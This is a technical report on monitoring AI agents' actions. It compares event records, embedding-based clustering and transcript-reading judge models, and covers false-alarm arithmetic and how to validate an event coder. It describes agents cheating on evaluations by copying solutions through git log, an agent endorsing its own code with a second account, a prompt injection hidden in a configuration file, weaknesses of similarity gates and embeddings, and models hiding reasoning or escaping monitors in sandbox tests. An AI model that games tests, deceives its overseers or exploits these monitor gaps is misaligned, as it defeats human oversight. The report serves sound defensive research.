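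Both the summaries and the comparison between groups reduced the number of actions a reviewer had to check. Without summaries, a reviewer would have had to check 31 actions instead of 3 to find the iQuest problem, presumably because actions from the same software project clustered together. Without the comparison, a reviewer would have had to check 62 actions instead of 4 on the impossible tasks. Replacing the summariser and the embedding model with ones from 2024 made little difference.

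Hodoscope is cheap enough for large evaluations. A run on 11,855 actions cost about $35, mostly for the summaries. At the same price per action, summarising Elastic's 13 million logged events would cost about $38,000.

But the tool needs a suitable comparison group, and it has little advantage if every group misbehaves equally often. A very rare act may also fail to form a visible cluster. The roughly 700 OpenAI agents that later attacked Hugging Face would probably have stood out from agents on other exercises. The agent in the AI Security Institute's test that created a second GitHub account to endorse its own code was a single run, so it might have appeared only as a few unusual points.

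### The judge that passed `git log`

Zhong and colleagues argue that a reviewer needs a tool like this because a language model may not detect a new kind of cheating. They showed Claude Opus 4.6 one of iQuest's `git log` actions and asked whether anything was suspicious. The model classified it as "a routine investigation step". When they described the known exploit and asked again, it detected the problem.

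This example covers one action and one model, and programmers do use `git log` routinely. The model's input contained only that action, so its answer might have been different if the input had also shown the agent copying the solution. Hodoscope helped because a person looked at the cluster and understood what the agents were doing, since Hodoscope itself doesn't judge actions.

The examples a reviewer finds this way can also help a language model detect cheating, though not always. Zhong and colleagues picked six examples of cheating from the Hodoscope map and added them to the instructions for four models that read whole transcripts. GPT-4o-mini's AUROC rose from 0.619 to 0.684, but GPT-5.4-mini's, the highest of the four, fell from 0.967 to 0.926. At a cut-off that flagged 5% of honest transcripts, the share of cheating that GPT-5.4-mini caught fell from 86% to 58%. Zhong and colleagues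 suggest that the examples may have made it focus too much on those particular tricks.

### What the summaries leave out

Hodoscope instructs its summariser to omit file paths and the names of libraries, functions and modules, so two agents that do the same thing in different projects should get almost identical summaries. This makes behaviour easier to compare, but it removes much of the information about what each agent acted on.

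A summary of the command that deleted 212 orders in Mara's shop might be "Deleted rows from a database table" and "For removing incomplete records". A deletion from a practice database would get the same summary and the same place on the map, so a reviewer would have to open the original action to look for the difference.

The summaries keep other parts of an event record. They capture part of event mode because the instructions require them to describe a failed action as a failure. "Failed to move a file" and "moved a file" should therefore have different summaries. The actor is also partly available, since each point belongs to a group and a transcript, but the tool doesn't record on whose behalf the agent acted.

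### Swapping actor and target

Even a summary that names both parties helps only if its embedding changes when they switch places. The simplest kind of embedding averages separate embeddings for each word, so it ignores word order. "The agent sent the file to PayLink" and "PayLink sent the file to the agent" then have identical embeddings and a similarity of exactly 1. Newer models account for word order, but to very different degrees.

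Li, Michail and colleagues (2025), in *Sentence Smith*, tested 29 embedding models on sets of three sentences, such as:

- *original:* The snake bites the tiger.
- *paraphrase:* A tiger is being bitten by a serpent.
- *changed meaning:* The tiger bites the snake.

A model passes if it rates the paraphrase as more similar to the original than the sentence with the changed meaning is. To make the changed sentences, a program converted each original into a graph of who does what to whom, altered the graph and turned it back into a sentence. Each alteration swapped two parts of the graph, added a negation, substituted an opposite or a broader word, or removed a detail. A separate model then kept only the sentences that clearly contradicted the original.

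The test used two collections of paraphrases. The average word overlap with the originals was 0.90 in one and 0.40 in the other. For five of the models, the table gives the share of tests each passed, with all kinds of change combined.

| Embedding model | Paraphrases with similar wording | Paraphrases with new wording |
|---|---|---|
| sentence-t5-large | 95.5% | 82.0% |
| all-mpnet-base-v2 | 91.3% | 70.5% |
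| nomic-embed-text-v1.5 | 89.8% | 66.2% |
| LaBSE | 97.3% | 55.3% |
| komninos | 91.4% | 32.6% |

LaBSE scored highest of all 29 models when the paraphrases reused the original words, but it passed only slightly more than half of the tests when the paraphrases used different words. Komninos, which averages word embeddings, failed two-thirds of the tests with different words. A high score on paraphrases that reuse the original words is therefore weak evidence that a model can distinguish meanings.

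Li and colleagues published the role-swap results for each model only as a chart. They report that sentence-t5-large did very well on every kind of change, and that all-mpnet-base-v2 was the most consistent across them. Their figures for all models together are more informative once we compare each change's share of the errors with its share of the tests. (The shares of the tests below are for the collection with new wording, where most of the errors occurred.)

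| Change | Share of tests | Share of errors |
|---|---|---|
| Swapped roles | 15.3% | 20.8% |
| Opposite word | 30.4% | 31.0% |
| Negation | 36.5% | 29.2% |
| Detail removed | 9.6% | 10.3% |
| Broader word | 8.2% | 8.7% |

Li and colleagues single out negation and opposites as the main weaknesses because these changes caused the most errors, but they were also the most common changes. Relative to their number, role swaps caused the most errors and negations the fewest. The 29 models failed 41.7% of the tests with new wording on average, so they must have failed roughly 57% of the role swaps (0.417 × 20.8 ÷ 15.3) and 33% of the negations. These figures are estimates because the published error shares may include both collections.

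Some of the role swaps were odd sentences. In one, "Jean-Marc Wenger, who lives in Klingau" became "Jean-Marc Klonau a Wenger resident", which changes the names and hardly tests who acted on whom. Most of the models were also small, and the best current ones may do better. General rankings don't show whether they would, because the tested model that ranked highest on a popular leaderboard came 19th of 29 here.

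### Roles inside a language model

Denning, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models know who did what to whom?*, ran a cleaner test with 94 simple sentences in which either party could plausibly be the actor. For "The lawyer saved the author", they compared two variants:

| Variant | Actor and target | Sentence structure |
|---|---|---|
| The author was saved by the lawyer | same | different |
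| The author saved the lawyer | swapped | same |

They calculated cosine similarities between the internal numbers that four language models produced for each sentence. BERT, GPT-2, Llama 2 and Persimmon all placed the original closer to the sentence with swapped roles than to the passive one with the same meaning. The 117 people who rated the same kinds of pairs judged the passive sentence closer, and rated the swapped sentence about as different from the original as one that also used other words and another structure.

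Size didn't help in this test, although Llama 2 and Persimmon are roughly 60 to 70 times as large as BERT and GPT-2. But all four are old models trained only to predict words. Embedding models get further training on similarity, which may make them more sensitive to roles.

The models' sentence representations contained some information about roles. Denning and colleagues wrote 1,200 longer sentences with 12 structures, such as "It was the woman who was given the milk by the man", and trained simple classifiers to tell whether two sentences had the same actor. The classifiers that used these representations mostly had an accuracy below 60%, compared with 50% for guessing.

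They did better with attention heads, the parts of a language model that determine how much each word draws on the others. The best head in BERT allowed a classifier to be right 79% of the time. The verb in a sentence generally put more weight on the actor than on the target, whether the sentence was active or passive. (Denning and colleagues tested heads only in BERT, because in the other models a word cannot draw on later words.)

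A language model may therefore be able to identify who did what to whom even if its sentence embeddings barely reflect it. If so, prompting the model with questions about roles could work as a monitoring method where comparing its embeddings fails. Denning and colleagues didn't test the models with such questions.

### A similarity check that approved everything

Some agent systems already make decisions with a similarity cut-off. In *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, Frias (2026) audited a system that checks whether a rewritten instruction still means the same as the original and raises an alarm if their cosine similarity falls below 0.60.

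Frias gave the check 56 rewrites that changed the meaning, mainly through negations, weakened duties (such as "must" becoming "should") and changed quantities. It caught none of them, because even the lowest similarity, 0.832, was far above the cut-off. One original read "Withhold the study drug from any participant who reports chest tightness", and its rewrite, which began with "Administer", had a similarity of 0.9608.

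The check also approved all 15 faithful rewrites, so it approved everything it received. That gives a balanced accuracy of 0.50, the average of the share of bad rewrites caught (0) and the share of good ones approved (1). A stricter cut-off would not have fixed this. Even when Frias chose the cut-off using the test data, which inflates the result, balanced accuracy stayed below 0.58. Rewrites that weakened duties or changed quantities usually scored as more similar to the original than the faithful rewrites did.

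This happens because people usually reverse an instruction by changing one or two words but restate it with many new ones. Frias measured word overlap as the number of words two texts share divided by the number of distinct words across both. If the rest of the drug instruction stayed the same, the two versions share 10 of 12 words, an overlap of 0.83. In Frias's main test set, overlap averaged about 0.72 for natural reversals and 0.06 for full restatements. A score that depends mostly on wording will therefore rank many reversals above faithful restatements.

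The mathematical part of Rashid and Kellis's study found the same problem in two large, recent embedding models. For each heavily reworded problem, they searched for the original in a collection of 117,088 competition problems that included misleading near-copies. Neither model ranked the original first in any of 500 searches. In one case, a problem with one inequality reversed had a similarity of 0.860, higher than the 0.821 for the correct match, which used different variable names.

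Embeddings can do better when wording isn't a confounding factor. Frias built a set of 80 pairs in which reversals and faithful paraphrases had similar word overlap, and tested nine configurations of embedding models on it. The two best, bge and mxbai, separated total reversals from paraphrases with an AUROC of 0.79 to 0.90. The model in the audited check, a shortened version of nomic-embed-text-v1.5, performed at about chance on the full set. So some embeddings contain information about reversed meanings, but the choice of model matters a lot.

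The better models still weren't usable in the check. When Frias replaced the check's embedding model with mxbai, balanced accuracy was 0.433 on separately written examples, slightly worse than approving everything. The best cut-off depends on how much wording two texts share, and a check with one fixed cut-off cannot adjust for that. Frias also tried a formula that accounted for word overlap. It reached 0.750 on the examples used for the audit but only 0.533 on the separately written ones.

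These tests are small. Each combination of meaning and word overlap had ten pairs per task, one person supplied the labels, and Frias audited only one deployed system. The 95% confidence interval for bge's AUROC of 0.90 runs from 0.73 to 1.00. The edits also didn't focus on swapped roles, so the evidence on actor and target comes from the other two studies.

An operator can test its own embedding model on pairs of sentences from its logs. For example, "the agent sent the customer file to PayLink" should be closer to "PayLink received the customer file from the agent" than to "PayLink sent the customer file to the agent". If it isn't, the monitor needs another source for the actor and target, such as separate fields, which some methods combine with embeddings.

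## When would event records catch more than embeddings or a model reading the whole transcript?

Event records should help most when an agent takes a normal action on the wrong target, or when harm is visible only from several actions taken together. A language model that reads the whole transcript is better at noticing harm that the codebook doesn't cover, and it can read plans that the agent never carried out. Embeddings are most useful for finding new kinds of behaviour in large collections of transcripts.

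Nobody seems to have run all three methods on the same transcripts. In the table below, "measured" means a study tested something close to this kind of monitor on agent runs, and "inferred" means the verdict follows from how the method works or from tests on other texts. For event records, the tested monitors were fixed rules or profiles of tool calls, with no fields for event mode or for the person the agent was acting for.

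| Case | Event records | Embeddings | Model reading the transcript |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right action, wrong target | good if the target field is right (measured) | poor (inferred) | mixed (measured) |
| Harm that no category covers | miss it (measured) | can reveal it if one group does it often (measured) | often catches it (measured) |
| Harm spread over several steps | good for fixed workflows (measured) | poor alone, useful as a second check (measured for loops) | mixed (measured) |
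| Harm spread over several agents | good if the records link the agents (inferred) | poor (inferred) | poor if it reads one transcript at a time (inferred) |
| Familiar act, unfamiliar words | good for tool calls, poor for keyword rules (inferred, measured) | depends on the embedding model (inferred) | good (inferred) |
| Plan never carried out | only if the coder also reads the agent's text (inferred) | may find similar plans (inferred) | best, while the agent writes its plans down (inferred) |

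### The right action on the wrong target

A clinic's assistant that sends a patient with foot pain to the ear, nose and throat department has taken a normal action with the wrong target. Liu, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *TraceAegis*, built a monitor that can detect such mistakes. It first learns from normal runs:

1. It works out which tools the agent uses before which others, and arranges them in levels. The clinic's agent looks up symptom keywords and analyses the patient's description before it contacts any department.
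2. It splits each run along these levels, so a run that involves two departments becomes two shorter units.
3. A language model summarises similar units as a rule, such as "knee pain or arm pain leads to orthopaedics".

The monitor then flags a new run if it contains an unfamiliar unit or breaks one of the rules.

Liu and colleagues tested it on a simulated clinic agent and a simulated purchasing agent. For each, half of the 300 abnormal runs had an unfamiliar sequence of tool calls. The other half had a familiar sequence with contents that didn't fit together, which includes wrong targets but also other mismatches. The table compares two language models judging the clinic runs alone and with TraceAegis. (The false alarms are calculated from the published precision and accuracy, which imply that the test included 300 normal runs.)

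| Monitor | Familiar sequence, wrong contents (of 150) | Unfamiliar sequence (of 150) | False alarms (of 300) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B alone | 120 | 113 | 6 |
| GPT-OSS-120B with TraceAegis | 149 | 142 | 23 |
| DeepSeek-V3 alone | 113 | 120 | 15 |
| DeepSeek-V3 with TraceAegis | 148 | 141 | 10 |

TraceAegis missed one or two of the 150 mismatches, while the models alone missed 30 and 37. But with GPT-OSS-120B, it raised almost four times as many false alarms as the model alone. In the purchasing test, it increased F1 from 0.648 to 0.936 for GPT-OSS-120B and from 0.842 to 0.932 for DeepSeek-V3.

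The same language model was the judge with and without TraceAegis, so the gain came from giving it structured records and rules about what is normal. But both agents followed a fixed workflow. A coding agent may order its steps differently for every task, which would give TraceAegis far fewer stable units to learn from.

TraceAegis depended on dividing the runs correctly. When Liu and colleagues removed the levels, F1 in the clinic test fell to 0.499 for GPT-OSS-120B and 0.756 for DeepSeek-V3. The models had scored 0.865 and 0.850 without TraceAegis, so badly divided records were worse than none. One of the resulting rules mixed up visits to gynaecology, gastroenterology and oncology. An event coder that merges separate actions could mislead a monitor in the same way.

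A record also needs to include the action's target for any of this to work. *Beyond Single-Turn Confidence* (2026) notes that methods which compare only the types of action ignore the tools' arguments, so they would treat deleting from a practice database the same as deleting from the live one. Models that read transcripts can also miss a wrong value in a tool call, which *BabelJudge* (2026) calls "argument blindness".

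Clear instructions may keep a model that reads the whole transcript from missing faults. In *trajectory-judge*, Mohammadi (2026) simulated a customer-support desk and planted one fault in each of 300 runs. In 50 of them the agent refunded the wrong amount, and in another 50 it looked up the policy for a product that didn't exist. Qwen2.5 14B, a fairly small model, found all 100 of these faults when Mohammadi told it to check every step. These runs had only about six steps, so the result may not hold for transcripts with hundreds.

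### Harm that no category covers

Mohammadi also tested eight fixed rules on the same runs. The rules covered, for example, the order of certain actions, the refund amount and the customer's identity.

| Planted fault (50 runs each) | Found by the rules | Found by the model checking each step |
|---|---|---|
| Policy looked up for an invented product | 50 | 50 |
| Refund without the eligibility check | 50 | 50 |
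| Refund of an unauthorised amount | 50 | 50 |
| Agent stops before acting or replying | 50 | 48 |
| Order looked up again instead of the policy | 0 | 50 |
| Invented promise in the reply | 0 | 9 |

Neither monitor raised a false alarm on 100 normal runs. The rules missed every fault of the last two types because no rule required the agent to read the policy or checked the text of its reply. These misses illustrate the problem but don't measure how common it is, because Mohammadi chose both the rules and the faults.

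The model wasn't reliable on uncategorised harm either. It found every repeated lookup, but eight of the nine invented promises it caught used the same sentence. The rules and the model together would have found 259 of the 300 faults, compared with 257 for the model alone and 200 for the rules alone. Most of the remaining misses would be promises, which a monitor could check against the shop's written policy.

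Adding a rule after each discovery can create new false alarms. Mohammadi wrote a rule that required tool calls to follow a set order. It caught all 50 repeated lookups and flagged none of the normal scripted runs. But when a real agent worked at the same desk, the rule flagged 27 of the 47 runs that the original rules had passed. The agent could evidently do acceptable work in a different order.

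An event coder can reduce the risk by including an OTHER category. Dubois and colleagues recommend asking a model to explain each use of such a category, so that researchers can spot new patterns. This only works if the model uses OTHER when an action doesn't fit the other categories. It might well miss the `git log` trick that Hodoscope found, because the command looks like an ordinary READ.

### Harm spread over several steps

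Liu and colleagues also tested TraceAegis on a company's agent for finding software vulnerabilities. The agent normally analyses some code, runs a test and then writes a report. In one attack, hidden instructions in a configuration file made it write the report before running the test. Both steps are normal, so only their order showed the problem. TraceAegis caught 132 of 140 planted changes to the agent's workflow. That figure is recall, and doesn't measure how often the monitor would flag the company's normal runs.

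Loops are another problem that a single step can't reveal. George, Ray and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Cycle Detection in Agentic Applications*, ran a stock-market agent 1,575 times. In 57 runs it got stuck in a bad loop, for example by repeatedly fetching information it already had. They compared four ways of finding these runs:

| Method | Bad loops found (of 57) | False alarms | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
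| Structure: unusually frequent links between steps | 25 | 525 | 0.08 |
| Structure: unusually frequent sequences of steps | 50 | 114 | 0.45 |
| Similarity of the steps' outputs | 52 | 267 | 0.28 |
| Frequent sequences, then similarity | 49 | about 30 | 0.72 |

The paper's summary gives 0.08 as the result for structure alone, but that score comes from the weaker of the two structural methods. The stronger one scored 0.45, which is the fairer figure to compare with the 0.72 for structure plus the similarity check. Adding that check removed about 84 of the 114 false alarms and missed one real loop that structure alone had caught. George and colleagues chose the cut-offs using the same runs they scored the methods on, so all four methods would probably do worse on new runs.

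The structural methods ignored the tools' arguments, so an agent that fetched share prices for five companies could look as if it were repeating itself. Comparing embeddings also worked poorly on these runs, because long tables of daily prices have similar embeddings even when the companies' prices differ substantially.

An event record with the company in the target field should distinguish looking up one company five times from looking up five companies once each. Nobody has tested this on George and colleagues' data. The record would also need the time or the result, since an agent may have a good reason to check the same price again an hour later.

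The advantage could be larger when several agents are involved. Suppose one agent copies `customers.csv` to a shared folder as `report_old.csv`, and a second agent emails that copy to an outside company. A model reading only the second transcript would see an agent sending an old report. A query over both agents' event records could trace the emailed file back to `customers.csv`, but only if the first agent's record includes both file names and the coder got them right.

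Structured information can also help a model that reads the transcript. *Back to Basics* (Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2026) found that typed notes on each action's effects made all six of the weaker models tested better at ranking harmful transcripts above harmless ones.

### Familiar acts in unfamiliar words

Dubois and colleagues give an example of how wording can cause a monitor to miss behavior. Agents were doing unexpectedly badly in hacking exercises, and some transcripts showed them refusing to continue. The researchers searched for "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry". The search found a few refusals, but models from different generations refused in different ways, and some clear refusals contained none of these words.

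An event coder that relied on a dictionary for messages would have the same problem. A language model should recognise a refusal in new words, whether it fills in the fields or reads the whole transcript. Embeddings are less predictable, because some models in the *Sentence Smith* test handled new wording far better than others.

Records based on system calls can capture an agent's actions without relying on the transcript's wording. In one run that Bühler and colleagues examined, a single action in the transcript contained code for looking up seven article titles, while the system calls showed 35 connections to Crossref, a database of academic publications. A rule about outside connections would work no matter how the agent wrote the code, but it would not show whether a connection was harmful or what a misleading message to a colleague meant.

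### Plans that the agent never carries out

Suppose an agent writes that it will delete the backups if the next test fails, and the test passes. The tool log contains nothing about the backups, so an event coder can record the deletion as planned only if it also reads the agent's text. Such a record could be a useful warning, because the test may fail next time.

OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* reports that monitors given only a model's actions and final outputs do far worse than monitors given its reasoning. This is the closest measurement, although it isn't specific to abandoned plans. An event coder that ignores reasoning would presumably lose some of the same information. An embedding monitor could search for plans that resemble a known bad one, but it might also return messages in which the agent rejects such a plan.

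But reasoning is becoming a less reliable source. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor agents are weakening, some faster than the AI Security Institute had expected. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), describes the main results. Without writing out any working, GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for earlier models was about six minutes. Recent models are also better at leaving particular information out of their reasoning when researchers tell them to, although they still do this poorly over very long texts. The Institute has no figures on how often models do this in ordinary use.

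OpenAI's researchers expect the trend to continue. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that better pretraining helps models reason without writing anything down, and that reinforcement learning can give them more control over what they write. These are indirect measures of monitorability, but both suggest that models will become harder to monitor.

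Monitoring an agent's actions therefore becomes more important, but also harder. If an agent no longer writes why it deleted a folder, the record of the deletion survives, but a monitor has less evidence about whether it was a mistake, part of the task or something worse. The Institute also ran simulated tests in which it told models to escape from a restricted environment. In the least secure environment, with the developers' safeguards switched off, recent models got past a monitor that was given only their actions more often than earlier models did. The monitor caught almost all the escapes that needed the most complex actions.

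That last result suggests that requiring several separate permissions to reach a valuable system would help action-based monitors. A harmful act would then usually leave more records, whereas an agent that already has full access may need only one command.

### A worked example of false alarms

Harmful actions may be so rare that even an accurate monitor produces mostly false alarms. Suppose a company logs 13 million actions, about as many as Elastic did in two months, and that 1 in 100,000 is harmful. That makes 130 harmful actions. If a monitor catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless actions, the result is:

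| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 117 | 13 | 130 |
| Harmless | about 130,000 | about 12.87 million | about 13 million |

Only about one alarm in 1,100 is real. Reviewing every alarm for one minute would take nearly 2,200 hours, more than a year of full-time work. For half of the alarms to be real, the monitor could wrongly flag only about one harmless action in 111,000.

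No test in this section comes close to establishing such a low rate. Mohammadi's model raised no false alarms in 100 normal runs, but the true rate could still be as high as 3.6%, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval. If 5% of runs contained a fault, precision at that rate would be only 55%. To be 95% confident that the rate is below one in 100,000, a tester would need about 300,000 harmless cases without a single false alarm. (The "rule of three" gives an upper limit of roughly 3 ÷ *n* after *n* cases with no errors.)

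Event records can help by narrowing the search. Suppose a query for completed changes to live systems selects 130,000 of the 13 million actions, including 100 of the 130 harmful ones. A model with the same error rates then reads only those actions. It correctly flags 90 harmful ones and raises about 1,300 false alarms, so about one alarm in 15 is now real.

The company would miss 40 harmful actions instead of 13, because 30 never reached the model. The real results would probably be worse than calculated, since a harmless change to a live system looks more like a harmful one than the average action does. Even so, 1,400 alarms in two months is manageable. Reviewers could use some of the time they save to read a random sample of the actions the query left out.

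### Cost, speed and ease of audit

| | Event records | Embeddings | Model reading the transcript |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | very low for fields a parser can fill, higher where a model is needed | about $3 per thousand actions in Hodoscope, mostly for summaries | usually highest, because the model reads everything |
| Speed | fast with a parser | 32 milliseconds per plan for Trajectory Guard | at least 557 milliseconds per plan in the same test |
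| Audit | a person can check each field against the log | a person has to open the original actions to see why they are close | the model gives reasons, but they may not be the real ones |

The cost of event records depends mainly on how many fields need a language model. If every action needed one, coding the transcripts might cost about as much as Hodoscope's summaries. Once the records exist, a company can use them for many questions, whereas a model that reads transcripts may have to reread them all for each new question.

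Running a model several times isn't necessarily worth the extra cost. Mohammadi's majority vote over three answers from the same model found slightly fewer faults than a single answer (84.3% instead of 85.7%) and raised one false alarm instead of none.

Records are also easier to audit because a reviewer can see exactly what differs between two runs. Bühler and colleagues compared three runs in which an agent checked a bibliography for invented references. All three passed every test. The researchers scored how similar the runs' commands were on a scale from 0 to 1. The first two runs scored 0.67 with each other, but the third scored only 0.36 with either of them. One reason was immediately visible in the records. The agent in the third run had used the download program `curl` 32 times, and the others had never used it. It had been searching Bing and DuckDuckGo after other lookups failed.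 A low cosine similarity between embeddings could also have flagged the third run as unusual, but a person would have had to read the transcript to find out why.

A record that is easy to audit can still be wrong. A reviewer who sees "repair agent, delete, practice database" may not open the log, and so may not learn that the database was the live one. Reviewers therefore need to check some harmless-looking records against the log.

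### How to validate an event coder

AISI's *A pipeline for transcript analysis using Inspect Scout* summarises the seven steps that Dubois and colleagues recommend. A researcher defines the purpose, organises the transcripts, reads some of them, refines the question, designs an automated scanner, validates it and uses the results. An event coder is a scanner that produces several answers at once, so most of the extra work is in validation.

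Which errors matter depends on the purpose. A coder that confuses READ with RUN may be good enough for measuring how often agents delete data outside their task, but one that confuses two databases is not.

Dubois and colleagues removed incomplete runs from the transcripts, which makes sense for comparing test scores. For oversight, it is better to keep them, because a run that crashed or that somebody stopped may contain the incident.

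Researchers should also check who produced each line of the log. *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* (2026) examined 2,334 public records of an airline customer-service agent and found that 68% contained actions by the automated grader. To calculate a score, the grader had replayed the correct actions through the same software, which added them to the agent's list of actions. In 58 records, the agent had made no tool calls, but the record showed the complete correct sequence. An event coder could have identified each of these actions correctly but attributed them to the agent instead of the grader.

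People need to code a sample of transcripts by hand, without seeing the program's answers. Dubois and colleagues advise taking extra examples of rare but important cases, much as King and Lowe did for news, and suggest looking at runs with errors and at successful runs that were suspiciously short. The researcher then has to weight the results to reflect how common each kind of case is.

Missed events are the hardest to estimate. Suppose a coder labels 1,000 of 100,000 actions as deletions. People check 200 of these and find that 180 are correct, which implies about 900 real deletions. They also check 500 of the other 99,000 actions:

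| Deletions found among the 500 | Estimated number missed | Estimated recall |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100% |
| 1 | 198 | 82% |
| 2 | 396 | 69% |

One extra deletion in the sample changes the estimate by 13 to 18 percentage points. A more efficient check would cover more of the actions where misses are likely, such as scripts and commands with no output, and a smaller random sample of the rest.

The researcher should report agreement separately for each field, because a single score for the whole record would hide which field causes the trouble. AISI says that one person may be enough to check an objective question, while a subjective one may need several. The agent's identifier and the line number are objective, so they are quick to check. Whether the task authorised an action is more subjective, so at least two people should decide it independently, and the researcher should report how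 often they agreed before discussing the difficult cases. If they agree on only 70% of actions, a program that agrees with one of them 70% of the time may be doing as well as a person. The researcher should also report the share of records in which every field is right.

Small samples give wide error margins. If the coder gets 18 of 20 deletions right, its measured accuracy is 90%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 68% to 99%.

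Planted faults provide test cases with known answers, but a high detection rate can be misleading. Mohammadi gave one model only the customer's request and the agent's final reply. For four types of fault that didn't affect the reply, the model flagged between 34% and 76% of the runs. It flagged the same runs just as often without the planted faults, so it hadn't detected the faults. A test of an event coder should likewise include both versions of a run, for example one in which the agent deletes a test file and one in which it deletes the live database.

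The coder should process the same transcripts again with the codebook's categories in a different order, since small models changed about a fifth of their codes in such a test on news. Some models also give different answers to an identical prompt, so the original codebook should be run twice to measure that variation. If 4% of the codes change between identical runs and 10% change when the order is reversed, the order probably accounts for about six points. Researchers should check each field and category separately.

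**Unseen agents and tasks.** A coder may do well because it has learned one agent's log format or the file names in one set of tasks. To test for this, researchers should set aside whole agents and whole tasks, because a random split would put the same agents and tasks in both parts. They should report four scores, one for each combination of familiar or new agents with familiar or new tasks. The score for new agents on new tasks is the best guide to how well the coder will do after a company replaces its agent. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (2026), a survey of methods for turning agent logs into structured data, lists the ability to work across different logs among its criteria.

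Even after these checks, some events will be missing. The AI Security Institute revised one of its monitors several times to reduce false alarms, then estimated how many cases of cheating the monitor missed by testing it on cases people had already found. It still reports the monitor's counts as lower bounds. A company that counts unauthorised deletions should also report its count as a lower bound, and publish the estimated recall next to it.
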